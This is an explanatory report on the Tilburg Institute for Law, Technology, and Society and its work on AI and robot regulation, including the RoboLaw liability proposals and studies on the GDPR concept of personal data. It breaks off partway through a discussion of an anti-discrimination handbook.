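# The Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) and AI regulation

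## What the institute is and how it works

The Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) is a department of Tilburg Law School, in the south of the Netherlands. Its staff study and teach how law and other forms of regulation should respond to new technology. Their subjects include artificial intelligence (AI), robots, data markets, cybercrime, health technology and energy networks. Lawyers work there alongside philosophers, sociologists, political scientists and economists, and they write for ministries and European institutions as well as for other academics.

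### Origins, names and people

Tilburg University's accounts of when TILT was founded differ by a year. TILT's joint annual report for 2021–2022 (TILT, 2023) gives 1994, while the university's staff page for the founder, law professor Corien Prins, gives 1995. The institute's anniversaries fit the earlier date. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported on the 25th in 2019, and TILT planned its 2024 conference around the 30th.

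The institute was small for a long time. *TILT Institute for Law, Technology, and Society*, an undated profile written for FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, gives its size as 25 researchers. The institute had about 30 staff in January 2016, when it advertised an *Assistant Professorship in Data Ethics, Law, and Policy* (2016), and about 80 by 2021, with researchers from more than 25 countries.

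Some of that growth probably came from a reorganisation. According to EU-Citizen.Science's *Tilburg University*, a profile on a European research platform, TILT merged with the Tilburg Law and Economics Center (TILEC) in 2019 to form the department of Law, Technology, Markets, and Society (LTMS). "Merged" may be too strong. The law school's job advertisement *Associate Professor Philosophy of Data Driven Technology* (2020) described LTMS as the home of both. TILEC also still exists as a separate research centre, and several TILT staff belong to it.

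The institute was using its old name, TILT, again by the end of 2021, though the formal change may have come later. The date has to be inferred from job advertisements. Tilburg University advertised postdoctoral positions at LTMS that were to start by September 2021, but a later advertisement for a *Professor of Digital Technology Regulation*, with a deadline of 5 December 2021, used the name TILT. The annual report, published in 2023, uses TILT for the whole department, including the competition lawyers.

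Ronald Leenes, who works on the regulation of technology, headed the department for seven and a half years, until February 2022. His successor, Saskia Lavrijssen, a specialist in energy regulation, left in March 2024 to become a dean at Radboud University, which announced the move in *Saskia Lavrijssen new Dean of Nijmegen School of Management*. The present head is Esther Keymolen, a philosopher of technology, according to her speaker's profile for the privacy conference CPDP. The Amsterdam Trust Summit's programme, EasyChair's *ATS 2025*, already listed her as head in August 2025.

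Keymolen studies what trust means for someone who uses an AI application. Others at TILT approach AI from human rights or security law. Tilburg University's research portal for spring 2026 lists a special journal issue on AI and human rights edited by Marco Bassini and G. Figueiredo Peluso Lopes. Figueiredo Peluso Lopes also works on the use of health records to train generative models, and M. Schulz and S. Pölle work on legal responses to AI-assisted bioterrorism. Since late 2025, the university has also had an endowed chair on the responsible use of AI in justice and security, positioned between TILT and the department of Cognitive Science and AI. Its holder, Francien Dechesne, keeps her post at Leiden (Universiteit Leiden, 2025).

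Prins has worked on AI in two capacities. At Tilburg she studies, among other things, what AI can and cannot contribute to judges' decisions. In 2017 she also became chair of the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government and parliament. In an interview for Tilburg University's *Kick-off of the TAISIG Talks* (2022), she said that the council was her main position and that she taught at Tilburg one day a week. *Mission AI*, which she presented at a university event, is the council's report, so any effect it had on Dutch policy should not be credited to TILT. Univers, the university's news site, reported that from March 2025 she would work across all faculties as a University Professor.

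### The research plan and the wide sense of regulation

TILT organises its research under a plan called "Regulating Socio-Technical Change", which covers technology both as an object of regulation and as a tool for regulating. For example, when a self-driving car causes an accident, lawyers have to ask whether the liability rules still fit. Technology is the tool when a public authority uses AI to take regulatory decisions. In both cases, researchers ask what the challenges for regulation are, how regulators should meet them, and who the regulators are and should be. Most projects are desk research, with some empirical work and some computational analysis of legal material.

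Three teams carry out the plan. The governance team, which Linnet Taylor led in 2022, studies how technology shifts power and how those in power use it. The fundamental rights and technology team, under Eleni Kosta, covers privacy, data protection, cybercrime and the effects of AI on rights. Inge Graef's competition and innovation team dealt with digital and energy markets. Leenes recalls in the annual report that the teams also arose because a head and a managing director with little support could no longer run a department of 80 people, so in 2021 they handed part of the management to the team leaders.

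Work on AI is spread across the teams. Tilburg University's *Research by TILT* emphasises "architectures of responsibility", meaning the organisational structures and technical designs that could make those who build or use AI answerable for it. The research programme also covers the automation of decisions by public bodies and the checks that a constitutional state should place on it.

All this assumes a broad idea of regulation. *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017), an article from the EU-funded RoboLaw project, defines regulation as an intentional attempt to influence the behaviour of people, or of other entities with the legal capacity to act. It uses the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's list of four means of regulation: law, markets, social norms and "architecture", the design of technology itself. Ways to curb speeding, for example, include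 fines (law), lower insurance premiums for careful drivers (markets), campaigns that make speeding embarrassing (social norms) and limiters that cap a car's speed (architecture).

Under this definition, regulation must be intentional, so a fuel shortage that happens to slow drivers down does not count. The target must also be a person or something with legal standing, and a robot is currently neither. Leenes and colleagues therefore prefer "robotics regulation" to "regulating robots", since the behaviour being regulated is that of the people who design, build or work with the machines. The four means of regulation also interact. For example, a market needs legal rules on competition, and a legislator can make a speed limiter compulsory.

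This is a broad view of the subject for a law school, and it complicates legal analysis. If a design choice or a price can count as regulation, lawyers have to extend the tests they normally apply to rules, such as who made them and whether anyone can challenge them, to things that do not look like rules. For example, a driver can contest a fine in court, but it is much less clear how they would contest a speed limiter.

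### The GDPR and the AI Act

Two European laws recur in TILT's work on AI. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and governs the processing of personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If nobody in a dataset is identifiable, the GDPR does not apply, even where the use of the data harms people as a group. An organisation that decides to process personal data needs a legal ground, such as consent or a public task, and must collect the data for a stated purpose. The people concerned have rights against it, including access and correction. Stricter rules protect sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. National supervisory authorities enforce the regulation and sit together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidelines on how to interpret it.

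The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is instead based on risk, and covers AI systems whether or not they process personal data. It bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems, in categories such as recruitment and policing, are lawful but must meet requirements that include data quality, documentation and human oversight. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The provider often does this assessment itself. Providers can rely on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a provider who follows that standard is presumed to comply. Separate provisions set transparency duties, for example on deepfakes, and duties for general-purpose AI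 models, the kind behind chatbots. The GDPR also still applies, so an employer whose high-risk software sorts job applications must comply with both laws.

### Who pays

The largest grant with a published amount is for ALGOSOC, a research programme on public values in a society that relies on algorithms. TILT puts the grant at over 30 million euros over ten years for the whole consortium, which is led by the University of Amsterdam, and gives no figure for its own share. According to Keymolen's Tilburg University research profile, the programme runs from October 2022 to October 2032 under Natali Helberger, with Prins, Taylor and Kosta among the co-leaders. The money comes from the Dutch education ministry through Gravitation, a scheme for large scientific consortia. ALGOSOC groups its results under justice, health and the media. Its members' work includes Isabella Banks's study of human oversight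 of AI in the Dutch judiciary, which was on the programme of ALGOSOC's *Digital Legal Talks 2026*.

Other national funding comes from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) and from the sector plan Digital Legal Studies, a collaboration of four law schools that TILT coordinates. In 2023, Prins won the Stevin Prize, which provides 1.5 million euros for further research (Univers, *Professor Corien Prins awarded with Stevin Prize*, 2023). The university also gave two researchers 30,000 euros to set up a design lab on access to justice.

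European funders matter as much to the research programme. The European Research Council (ERC) has funded work by Taylor's team on data and social justice around the world, and a project by Nadezhda Purtova on legal protection against harms from information. Purtova has since left for a chair at Utrecht University, so TILT's past projects do not all reflect its current expertise. The EU's Horizon Europe programme supports ENCRYPT, which studies ways to process data without exposing the people in it, and INCA, which studies the influence of digital platforms on European democracy.

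Dutch ministries also provide funding. The Ministry of Justice and Security's research centre (WODC) pays for Dechesne's chair and has commissioned work from TILT. The ministry is also responsible for the Dutch police, so it is funding research in a field where it has its own interests. This arrangement is common in Dutch policy research and is not evidence of bias, but readers of the results should know about it.

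### Routes to policymakers

Commissioned studies are the most direct route, because a public body has asked the question and expects an answer. In a study for the European Commission's justice department, Giorgio Monti, Thomas Tombal and Graef worked out criteria for "reasonable compensation", which is what a company may charge when the law requires it to give others access to its data. Dutch ministries have commissioned studies of the concept of personal data and of algorithmic discrimination, and the European Parliament has commissioned one on data governance. These commissions show that the clients wanted advice, but not whether they followed it.

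Some staff advise public bodies individually. In 2022 Kosta joined the EDPB's pool of experts, which supervisory authorities can draw on for help with supervision and enforcement. Keymolen has sat on an ethics panel of the national police since 2022 and has been part of a think tank on AI for the judiciary since May 2025. From 2023 to 2026 she also advised the finance ministry on the risk models and algorithms of the tax, customs and benefits authorities. These posts let researchers advise an organisation while it is still deciding, which a published article rarely does. However, outsiders can seldom trace what the advice changed.

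Public consultations are better documented. In 2022 the EDPB invited comments on its draft guidelines on facial recognition in law enforcement, a field where a separate directive, not the GDPR, sets most of the data protection rules. Bert-Jaap Koops, Kosta, Irene Kamara and Taner Kuru submitted a position paper on Kuru's initiative. TILT lists the paper under "impact", but submitting it doesn't show that it had any, since anyone may respond to a consultation. To show an effect, one would have to find a change between the draft and the final guidelines that addresses a point in the paper.

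TILT also runs venues where others can publish and meet. Leenes founded the journal *Technology and Regulation* in 2019 with help from colleagues. It is free to read, and reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. Leenes, *Technology And Regulation 2020*, describes the journal as covering AI, robotics and fields as distant as food technology, and uses the same broad notion of regulation as the institute. Articles in 2021 and 2022 covered subjects including predictive policing and algorithmic price discrimination.

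The conference, TILTing Perspectives, brings policymakers, practitioners and civil society together with academics. It is meant to take place every two years, but the seventh edition was held online in May 2021 and the eighth, according to the *TILTing 2024 Special Issue*, not until July 2024. The latest ran from 17 to 19 June 2026 in Tilburg. Its theme, according to TechReg's *TILTing 2026* (2026), was the governance of technology in a "multicentric world", and the call for participation included the question of whether values can survive when others shape the architecture of the digital world. The keynote speakers included Anu Bradford, known for her work on the global reach of EU regulation, who spoke remotely, and Michael Veale of University College London. EasyChair's *TILTING 2026* lists a session on the spillovers and harms of AI governance.

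Teaching is the slowest route. TILT's master's programme in Law and Technology drew about 150 to 170 students a year at the time of the annual report, and students have been able to attend in person or online since September 2023. They can take an elective on the regulation and governance of AI. Study in NL's *Law and Technology* lists the programme's three current tracks as privacy and security, competition and digital markets, and "just and sustainable technologies". TILT's staff also teach law and ethics to data science students at a joint academy in Den Bosch, where they want the subject to be part of the curriculum rather than optional for people who will go on to build the systems.

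## RoboLaw: proposals for European rules on robots

RoboLaw was an EU-funded research project on robots and the law from 2012 to 2014. Its researchers asked whether existing law could deal with robots and, where it could not, what legislators should change. The project produced the 2017 article by Leenes and colleagues and a set of guidelines. The guidelines reached the European Parliament in September 2014, a few months before the Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics.

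### Partners and method

The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, coordinated the project under Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law. The other main partners were TILT, the University of Reading and Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. A Berlin team also took part, according to Humboldt University of Berlin's *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe*. This team began a journal issue on human enhancement that the Munich team later finished. The EU contributed 1,497,966 euros, according to RoboLaw's *Project Description*. Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), an article from The Economist, puts the total budget at 1.9 million. The project was due to run for two years from March 2012, though Tilburg University's project page lists TILT as taking part until the end of June 2014.

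The researchers first surveyed existing law and found no legislation specific to robots in the countries they studied. They also decided that the field was too varied for a single answer, since some machines might need new rules and others only sensible changes to old ones. They therefore studied driverless vehicles, prostheses, surgical robots and care robots separately. Andrea Bertolini, a private lawyer in Pisa, described the procedure in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014). For each application, engineers explained how the technology worked, an ethical analysis followed, and lawyers then asked what incentives the current rules created and whether others would be better. The team chose these four applications for their novelty and likely effect on society, and because its engineers knew them. It left out drones and military robots.

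In RoboLaw, TILT studied the ethics and law of automated cars, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Maurice Schellekens wrote the chapter on self-driving cars. Tilburg also hosted workshops on human enhancement in 2012 and on robots and human values in 2013. Pisa studied prostheses and care robots and worked with Munich on surgical robots, so the proposals on healthcare robots are mainly Pisa's.

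Even the 2017 article, with Leenes as first author and Koops as a co-author, is only partly Tilburg's work. Three of the six authors were from Pisa, and much of the passage on liability repeats almost word for word a paper that two of those three wrote for the Parliament in 2014.

At a Stanford conference in 2013, a critic named Podsiadla cited RoboLaw as an example of rushing to new rules before assessing the ones that already apply. Bertolini replied in *Robots as Products*, an article from the same year, that the project had begun by describing existing law. He later claimed that the law is faster than technology. If someone invented a time machine and the first traveller did not come back, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors under existing law, and a judge would have to decide the case. Bertolini thought the useful question was how to regulate robots, since some law already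 covers them.

### What counts as a robot

Leenes and colleagues describe a robot along five dimensions:

- its nature, meaning what it is made of, which includes purely virtual robots
- its autonomy, or independence from human control
- its task
- the environment in which it operates
- its interaction with people

These dimensions help to compare robots, but they don't distinguish robots from other devices. The usual criteria don't either, because a surgical robot is hardly autonomous, a software robot has no body, and an industrial robot does not look human. RoboLaw therefore uses programmability as the criterion and defines a robot as something that can execute a program to carry out a task. By this definition, a traffic light and a driverless car are both robots and differ only in complexity. A surgical robot under a surgeon's direct control also qualifies, unlike a scalpel, because software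 translates the surgeon's movements.

The definition covers everything the project discusses, but it also includes washing machines and office printers. That would be a serious flaw in a statute, but it matters less here because the project's proposals apply to particular kinds of machine, and none depends on whether a device counts as a "robot". Bertolini thought a general definition pointless for the same reason, and pointed out that the word comes from science fiction.

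### Four dilemmas for regulators

The article links one dilemma to each of Lessig's four means of regulation. For law, the difficulty is keeping up with technology. A technology-neutral rule addresses an effect, such as injury to patients, so it can outlast any particular machine. However, the more abstract a rule is, the harder it is for a manufacturer to know what it requires, so neutral law tends to reduce legal certainty. Timing is also difficult, because early rules may block useful products, but companies may hesitate to invest while the law is unclear.

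With the da Vinci surgical robot, a surgeon sits at a console while a computer filters out hand tremor and scales the movements of the instruments inside the patient. At the time of RoboLaw, EU law treated the robot as a medical device, under the same general directive as scalpels and scissors. The directive covered the design and construction of devices but not surgeons' ability to use them, although operating through a console takes special training. Researchers in Pisa and Munich proposed a European certificate that surgeons would earn by training and passing an exam.

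Leenes and colleagues conclude that neutral drafting won't solve some cases, such as Neil Harbisson's. He cannot see colour and has an antenna fixed in his skull that turns colours into sound. The antenna also picks up colours that no human eye can see, so it is both a therapy and an enhancement, which policy usually treats differently. It is also unclear whether the antenna is his property or part of his body. If it is part of his body, the limits on bodily searches should protect it, and an office could not make him switch it off except perhaps for safety. Leenes and colleagues conclude that legislators have to ask again what they want to achieve by protecting the integrity of the person.

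For markets, the dilemma is between encouraging innovation and protecting people's safety and rights. Manufacturers who must pay for damage have a reason to build safer products, but if they cannot estimate how much they will owe, they may not build the product at all. TILT examined automated cars and found this "chilling effect" to be a distinct possibility. It suggested insurance as a remedy, because insurance can spread the cost and still leave manufacturers a reason to make safe cars. It thought the Swedish system deserved serious consideration, since it lets people injured in a car claim from that car's insurer without first having to establish who caused the accident.

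The evidence that liability was holding back driverless cars was thin. Leenes and colleagues mention that Volvo's chief executive promised in October 2015 to accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode, so at least one manufacturer thought it could carry the risk. They also argue that special liability rules should depend on how desirable a technology is for society, not on how autonomous it is. That seems right, but it gives every manufacturer a reason to present its product as desirable, and they warn that industry may capture the regulators.

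Regulators face the question of whether to follow social norms or try to change them. Many people dislike the idea of robots replacing nurses or drivers, while governments may want automation for safety or efficiency. The article argues that regulators should first find out which values are at stake, because the same machine can affect people's autonomy in opposite ways. A driverless car takes something away from a person who loves driving but gives a blind person new freedom. A care robot that watches an elderly man may let him move around more safely or end up keeping him indoors. The article also describes a smart home for a man with dementia that turned off the cooker and taps if he left them on, but let him override it. The designers reached this compromise through consultation, which is easier for one home than for a whole country.

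The last dilemma concerns rules built into technology, where making a rule more effective can make it less legitimate. Technology can make a rule impossible to break, even one that no legislature has approved. Film companies, for example, divided the world market by building region codes into DVDs and players, without a vote in any parliament. Traffic rules built into a driverless car are more legitimate because a legislature made them, but users may still not know exactly what the software allows. The paper also takes up the British legal scholar Roger Brownsword's objection that people no longer choose to do right if technology prevents them from doing wrong.

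*Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots* (Leenes and Lucivero, 2014) separates three kinds of rules that discussions of robots tend to mix up. Laws *on* robots are legal rules for the people who design, make and use them, such as safety standards for car brakes and rules on who pays for damage. Laws *by* robots are limits that a robot's design places on its user, as when a car won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt. Laws *in* robots are norms that the machine itself has to observe, as when software stops a driverless car at a red light.

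Robots need built-in legal rules if they are to share streets and hospitals with people, but these rules are hard to write. Programmers can make a care robot blur faces in its camera images or delete data after use, but much of data protection law is deliberately open and needs judgement, so they cannot simply translate it into code. Rules also differ between countries, so a self-driving car has to be able to switch between them, for example to drive on the left in Britain.

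### When a care robot injures a patient

Suppose a robot in a nursing home is helping a patient out of bed when its grip fails, and the patient breaks a hip. The robot cannot be liable, so the patient has to find a person or company that is.

One way for the patient to claim compensation is to prove fault. For example, the nursing home may have skipped maintenance, or the manufacturer may have ignored reports of earlier falls. The patient must show that the defendant could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did, which becomes harder the more the robot adapts to its surroundings.

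Product liability, which the EU harmonised in Directive 85/374/EEC of 1985, is a form of strict liability, meaning that the producer pays for damage from a defective product even if the producer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The patient still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The producer also has defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time.

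Proof is difficult under both routes. The grip may have failed because of a worn motor, a software error, a dirty sensor or a sudden movement by the patient, or several of these together. The manufacturer usually holds the technical records, and the patient would need an expert to interpret them. The RoboLaw researchers noted that this uncertainty also makes it hard for manufacturers to estimate their risks. They did not consider heavier liability the obvious answer, since it could make robots safer and more acceptable but also slow their introduction.

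Bertolini and Palmerini proposed special rules for healthcare in their paper for the Parliament, part of the compilation *Upcoming issues of EU law* (2014). They wanted to separate safety from compensation. Detailed and frequently updated technical standards would make products safe, and a no-fault fund would compensate victims. In their scheme for prostheses, producers would pay a levy into the fund, perhaps with a state contribution, and users could no longer sue the producer of a certified device. Under the same scheme, the patient in the nursing home would only have to show that the robot was involved in the accident. Payment would be quick, though normally lower than a court award.

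The RoboLaw project justified this favourable treatment with the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which obliges states to promote assistive technology. The argument fits prostheses well. It also fits care robots that help disabled people live independently, but it is weaker for robots that a nursing home buys to save on staff.

Bertolini and Palmerini use American aviation to suggest that producers would still take care if nobody could sue them. A 1994 law shielded aircraft makers from many claims, and accidents did not increase. Leenes and colleagues cite research that accidents fell because users took more care. This is weak support for the scheme, because the law mainly protected makers from claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old, whose safety record was known. A new care robot has no such record, and a patient with dementia cannot compensate for its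 faults as a pilot might. The scheme would therefore depend heavily on the technical standards, and the project's own researchers doubted that private standards bodies would always put the public interest first.

### Whether a robot could be a legal person

All the legal systems that RoboLaw studied treated robots as tools rather than legal persons, and attributed the robots' actions to the people behind them. The researchers saw no obstacle in principle to making robots legal persons, since companies already are. A robot would need an entry in a register, property of its own and someone to represent it in court. It would also have to cope with vague duties, such as acting reasonably towards the other party to a contract, and the researchers left open whether robots ever could.

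Bertolini distinguished two reasons for making a robot a legal person. The first is that the robot is a being that deserves rights and duties. He rejected this because such a robot would have to set its own goals, which was still science fiction, and because nobody would want to buy a machine that chose whether to obey. The second reason is practical, since a robot companion could be a legal person in the way that a company is, with assets to compensate victims. The Pisa paper for the Parliament mentioned this as a possibility for personal robots.

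It is not clear what the practical version would add, though it is less strange than it sounds. Someone has to provide the robot's assets. If they are large enough to pay for serious injuries, compulsory insurance could provide the same compensation under simpler legal rules. Otherwise, the victim bears the rest of the loss while the owner and manufacturer are protected.

### The response in Parliament and the Commission

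The consortium released its *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* on 22 September 2014 and presented them two days later at a workshop of the Parliament's legal affairs committee. Bertolini and Palmerini wrote the workshop paper without a Tilburg co-author, but its section on driverless vehicles repeatedly cites the chapter by Tilburg's Schellekens. The section takes from that chapter the worry that strict liability might discourage manufacturers, and the argument for an EU-level solution so that owners can use their cars in every member state.

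On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Parliament could not make law by itself, so it asked the Commission for a proposal. The resolution, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), asks the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. Its most controversial passage suggests that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage".

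How much of this came from RoboLaw is uncertain. Insurance and funds are in the Pisa paper, but they are also standard ideas in accident law. The closest match is a passage on "risk management", which places liability on the person best able "to minimise risks and deal with negative impacts", whether or not that person was negligent. Sant'Anna School for Advanced Studies' *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation* uses nearly the same words to describe a proposal that Bertolini presented to the committee. The announcement is undated, so either text could have taken the wording from the other, but in both cases the link is with Pisa. The Parliament went against the project's advice in seeking a generally accepted definition of robots. The last clear trace of Tilburg's own influence is in the footnotes of the 2014 paper.

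The proposal for "electronic persons" drew most of the attention. In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to it in an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the Parliament overestimated what robots could do, and that the analogy with companies fails because people always direct a company. In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics*, Bertolini called personhood "a possible non-issue" and gave more weight to liability, testing and technical standards.

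The Commission replied in 2017 that it would examine the liability rules, but it did not take up the new legal status. Its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, since the law could hold existing people and companies responsible for the harm these systems cause. The Parliament itself abandoned the idea in an October 2020 resolution.

In September 2022, the Commission proposed two directives. One became the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software, including AI, as a product and makes claims easier to prove. If the injured patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively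 difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so a care robot sold in 2025 remains under the 1985 rules.

The new directive addresses the problem of proof that RoboLaw described, but not in the way the Pisa researchers recommended. It doesn't exempt producers of healthcare robots from claims or set up a no-fault fund for victims.

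The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over someone's fault, for example a nursing home's failure to supervise its robot. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault led to what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. A patient who blames the nursing home still has to rely on national law, which differs between member states.

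## Three studies on personal data, discrimination and data governance

In 2021 and 2022, TILT researchers completed three studies for public clients on how to govern data about people. The Dutch justice ministry's research centre (WODC) wanted to know how technical change affects the concept of personal data. The interior ministry wanted a guide to building AI that does not discriminate, and the European Parliament wanted models for governing data and AI fairly. Tilburg researchers were lead authors on all three, so the studies reflect TILT's own thinking more than RoboLaw does.

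### When almost everything is personal data

The WODC study takes up a problem that Nadezhda Purtova described four years earlier, while she worked at TILT. Purtova argues in *The law of everything* (2018) that almost all information could soon count as personal data, and that the GDPR would then apply to almost everything. Her argument covers all three elements of the definition of personal data: information, its relation to a person and the possibility of identifying that person.

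People become easier to identify as more data can be combined. By 2000, a ZIP code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Researchers later studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million unnamed people. If they knew where a cardholder had been on four occasions, they could usually find that person's whole record.

Purtova thinks the definition's other two elements, "information" and "relating to", are just as broad as identification, the only element most critics address. Machine learning can find patterns in data that mean nothing to a human reader, so she considers it safer to assume that all data carry information, even the number of leaves on a tree. Information can also relate to a person through its purpose or effect. A temperature reading is about the weather, for example, but it can relate to a farmer if an insurer uses it to set that farmer's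 premium.

Purtova argues that if all data can affect people, all data should trigger some protection, so she does not want a narrower definition of personal data. She worries that the GDPR imposes much the same demanding duties on everyone, and that organisations will ignore a law they cannot comply with. She would eventually drop the distinction between personal and non-personal data and scale the duties instead.

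Purtova's argument is weakest where it moves from what is possible to what is likely. The GDPR counts only the means of identification that someone is "reasonably likely" to use, and the number of leaves on a tree relates to nobody until someone uses it to judge or influence a person. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023) makes a similar objection, that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless. Purtova's practical point still holds, because an organisation often cannot know in advance what others will do with its data.

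### The study for the justice ministry

Weerwind (2022), then minister for legal protection, told parliament in *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* that the Dutch government had ordered the WODC study because new techniques had made it uncertain whether the GDPR applied to certain datasets. The resulting report, *The influence of (technical) developments on the concept of personal data*, by van der Sloot, van Schendel and Fontanillo López, draws on an analysis of the law and its history, a review of the technical literature, expert interviews and a workshop.

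They found that the legal status of data depends less and less on the data themselves and more on what the holder does with them. Suppose a hospital replaces the names in a file of patient records with codes and sends the file to a university. The hospital keeps the list that links codes to names, so the file is clearly personal data for the hospital. The university doesn't have the list and may be unable to identify anyone. But if the file includes postcodes and dates of birth, a researcher could match it with another dataset and recover some of the names. The same file can therefore be personal data for one holder and not for another, and its status can change quickly.

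The distinction between personal and non-personal data matters because the GDPR restricts the use of personal data, while another EU regulation discourages restrictions on the flow of non-personal data. The technical experts whom van der Sloot and colleagues consulted did not recognise such a sharp boundary. They saw anonymity as a matter of degree, since identification becomes easier with more effort, money and time. Under the law, anyone who keeps a dataset for ten years should also consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth.

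Statistics can also reveal personal data. Combining two datasets that contain no personal data can expose it, and "database reconstruction attacks" can often recover the age, sex, ethnicity and location of about half the people counted in a census from the published tables. The experts expected no technical breakthrough that would restore anonymity, mainly because more and more data and tools are freely available.

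Van der Sloot and colleagues set out five ways in which the law could respond:

- leave the GDPR as it is and invest in compliance
- keep it but define the categories of data more precisely
- keep it but let more depend on context
- replace it with a law based on new categories, perhaps with a "GDPR-light" for non-personal data
- replace it with a law that has no fixed categories and looks at the harm in each case

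They did not choose between these options because, in their view, the choice depends on what data protection is for, which is a political question. Anonymous statistics need no direct regulation if the purpose is to protect individuals, but exempting them makes little sense if it is to limit the power of those who hold data. Clear categories give organisations certainty but are easy to get around, while a test based on context is harder to evade but less predictable.

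This restraint is defensible, but it made the report easy to disregard. Weerwind had promised parliament an assessment of the study's recommendations by March 2023. The reply came in April 2024. In an accompanying note, *Beleidsreactie op WODC-onderzoek De invloed van (technische) ontwikkelingen op het begrip persoonsgegevens* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2024), civil servants observed that the study contains no recommendations and has no direct application in policy.

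In his reply, the Minister voor Rechtsbescherming (2024) saw no immediate reason to change the law. He pointed out that the EU Court of Justice keeps adapting the definition of personal data, for example by ruling in March 2024 that a string of characters can qualify if it allows someone to identify a user. He also called the five strategies largely complementary. That is true of the three that keep the GDPR, but a law built on strict categories and a law without categories are alternatives. He promised to bring the findings to other member states in the EU's second evaluation of the GDPR. The letter opens with Purtova's argument but gives her current affiliation, Utrecht, so a reader would not learn that this idea also came from Tilburg.

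### The Court's ruling and the Commission's proposal

On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case much like that of the hospital file. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to people. Several shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, fell under a separate regulation for EU bodies, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

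The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient cannot identify the people behind the codes, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and it depends on whether that organisation can identify them at that time. In the example, the university might fall outside the GDPR, but the hospital would still have to tell its patients that the university would receive their records.

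The ruling only partly answers Purtova. It limits identifiability, since one holder's knowledge does not automatically make data personal for all others. But it confirms that the definition is broad in what counts as information relating to a person. The Court held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, with no need to examine its content, purpose or effect further.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that whether information is personal depends on who holds it. The amendment is part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

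The second part goes further than the Court. If the university passes the hospital file to a data broker that can match it with names, the file can be personal data under the Court's case law for the broker and indirectly for the university, because the university made the identification possible. The proposed wording would give the university a good argument that the GDPR never applied to it. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS urged legislators not to adopt the new definition. The proposal can take effect only if the Parliament and the Council agree on it. Until then, the present definition applies as the Court interprets it.

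The proposal resembles the third of the five strategies, because the status of data would depend more explicitly on who holds them. The resemblance is not evidence that the Tilburg study influenced the proposal, because the Commission presented the change as a response to the Court's case law, which is a simpler explanation. Van der Sloot and van Schendel, who co-wrote the study, later returned to the subject in their book *The Boundaries of Data* (2024).

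### A handbook against discrimination

The WODC study also notes that the GDPR in principle forbids processing data on ethnic origin, even though an organisation may need such data to check whether its algorithm treats ethnic groups differently. The earlier study for the interior ministry deals with such checks.

In October 2019, the ministry promised to turn public values into design principles for AI, starting with non-discrimination. It commissioned Tilburg researchers, Eindhoven University of Technology, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The team produced a research report, *Non-discriminatie by design*, and a practical handbook with the same title, which the ministry published in June 2021. Van der Sloot, Keymolen and Merel Noorman were the Tilburg authors.

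By then the childcare benefits scandal had shown why such a guide might be needed. For years the Dutch tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay their childcare benefits, which drove many into debt. It used a model that scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. According to BZK, the interior ministry, the Institute for Human Rights received many requests for rulings about the affair.

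That model explicitly used nationality as a criterion. The handbook focuses more on indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Such discrimination can be lawful if the aim is legitimate and the means are suitable, necessary and proportionate. For example, an employer may require good Dutch for a job with many Dutch-speaking customers, even though this excludes more foreigners than Dutch people.

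The handbook divides the development of an AI system into six phases and lists legal, technical and organisational questions for each. Suppose a city wants to use a model to select welfare claims for a fraud check, and one of the model's variables is the claimant's postcode.

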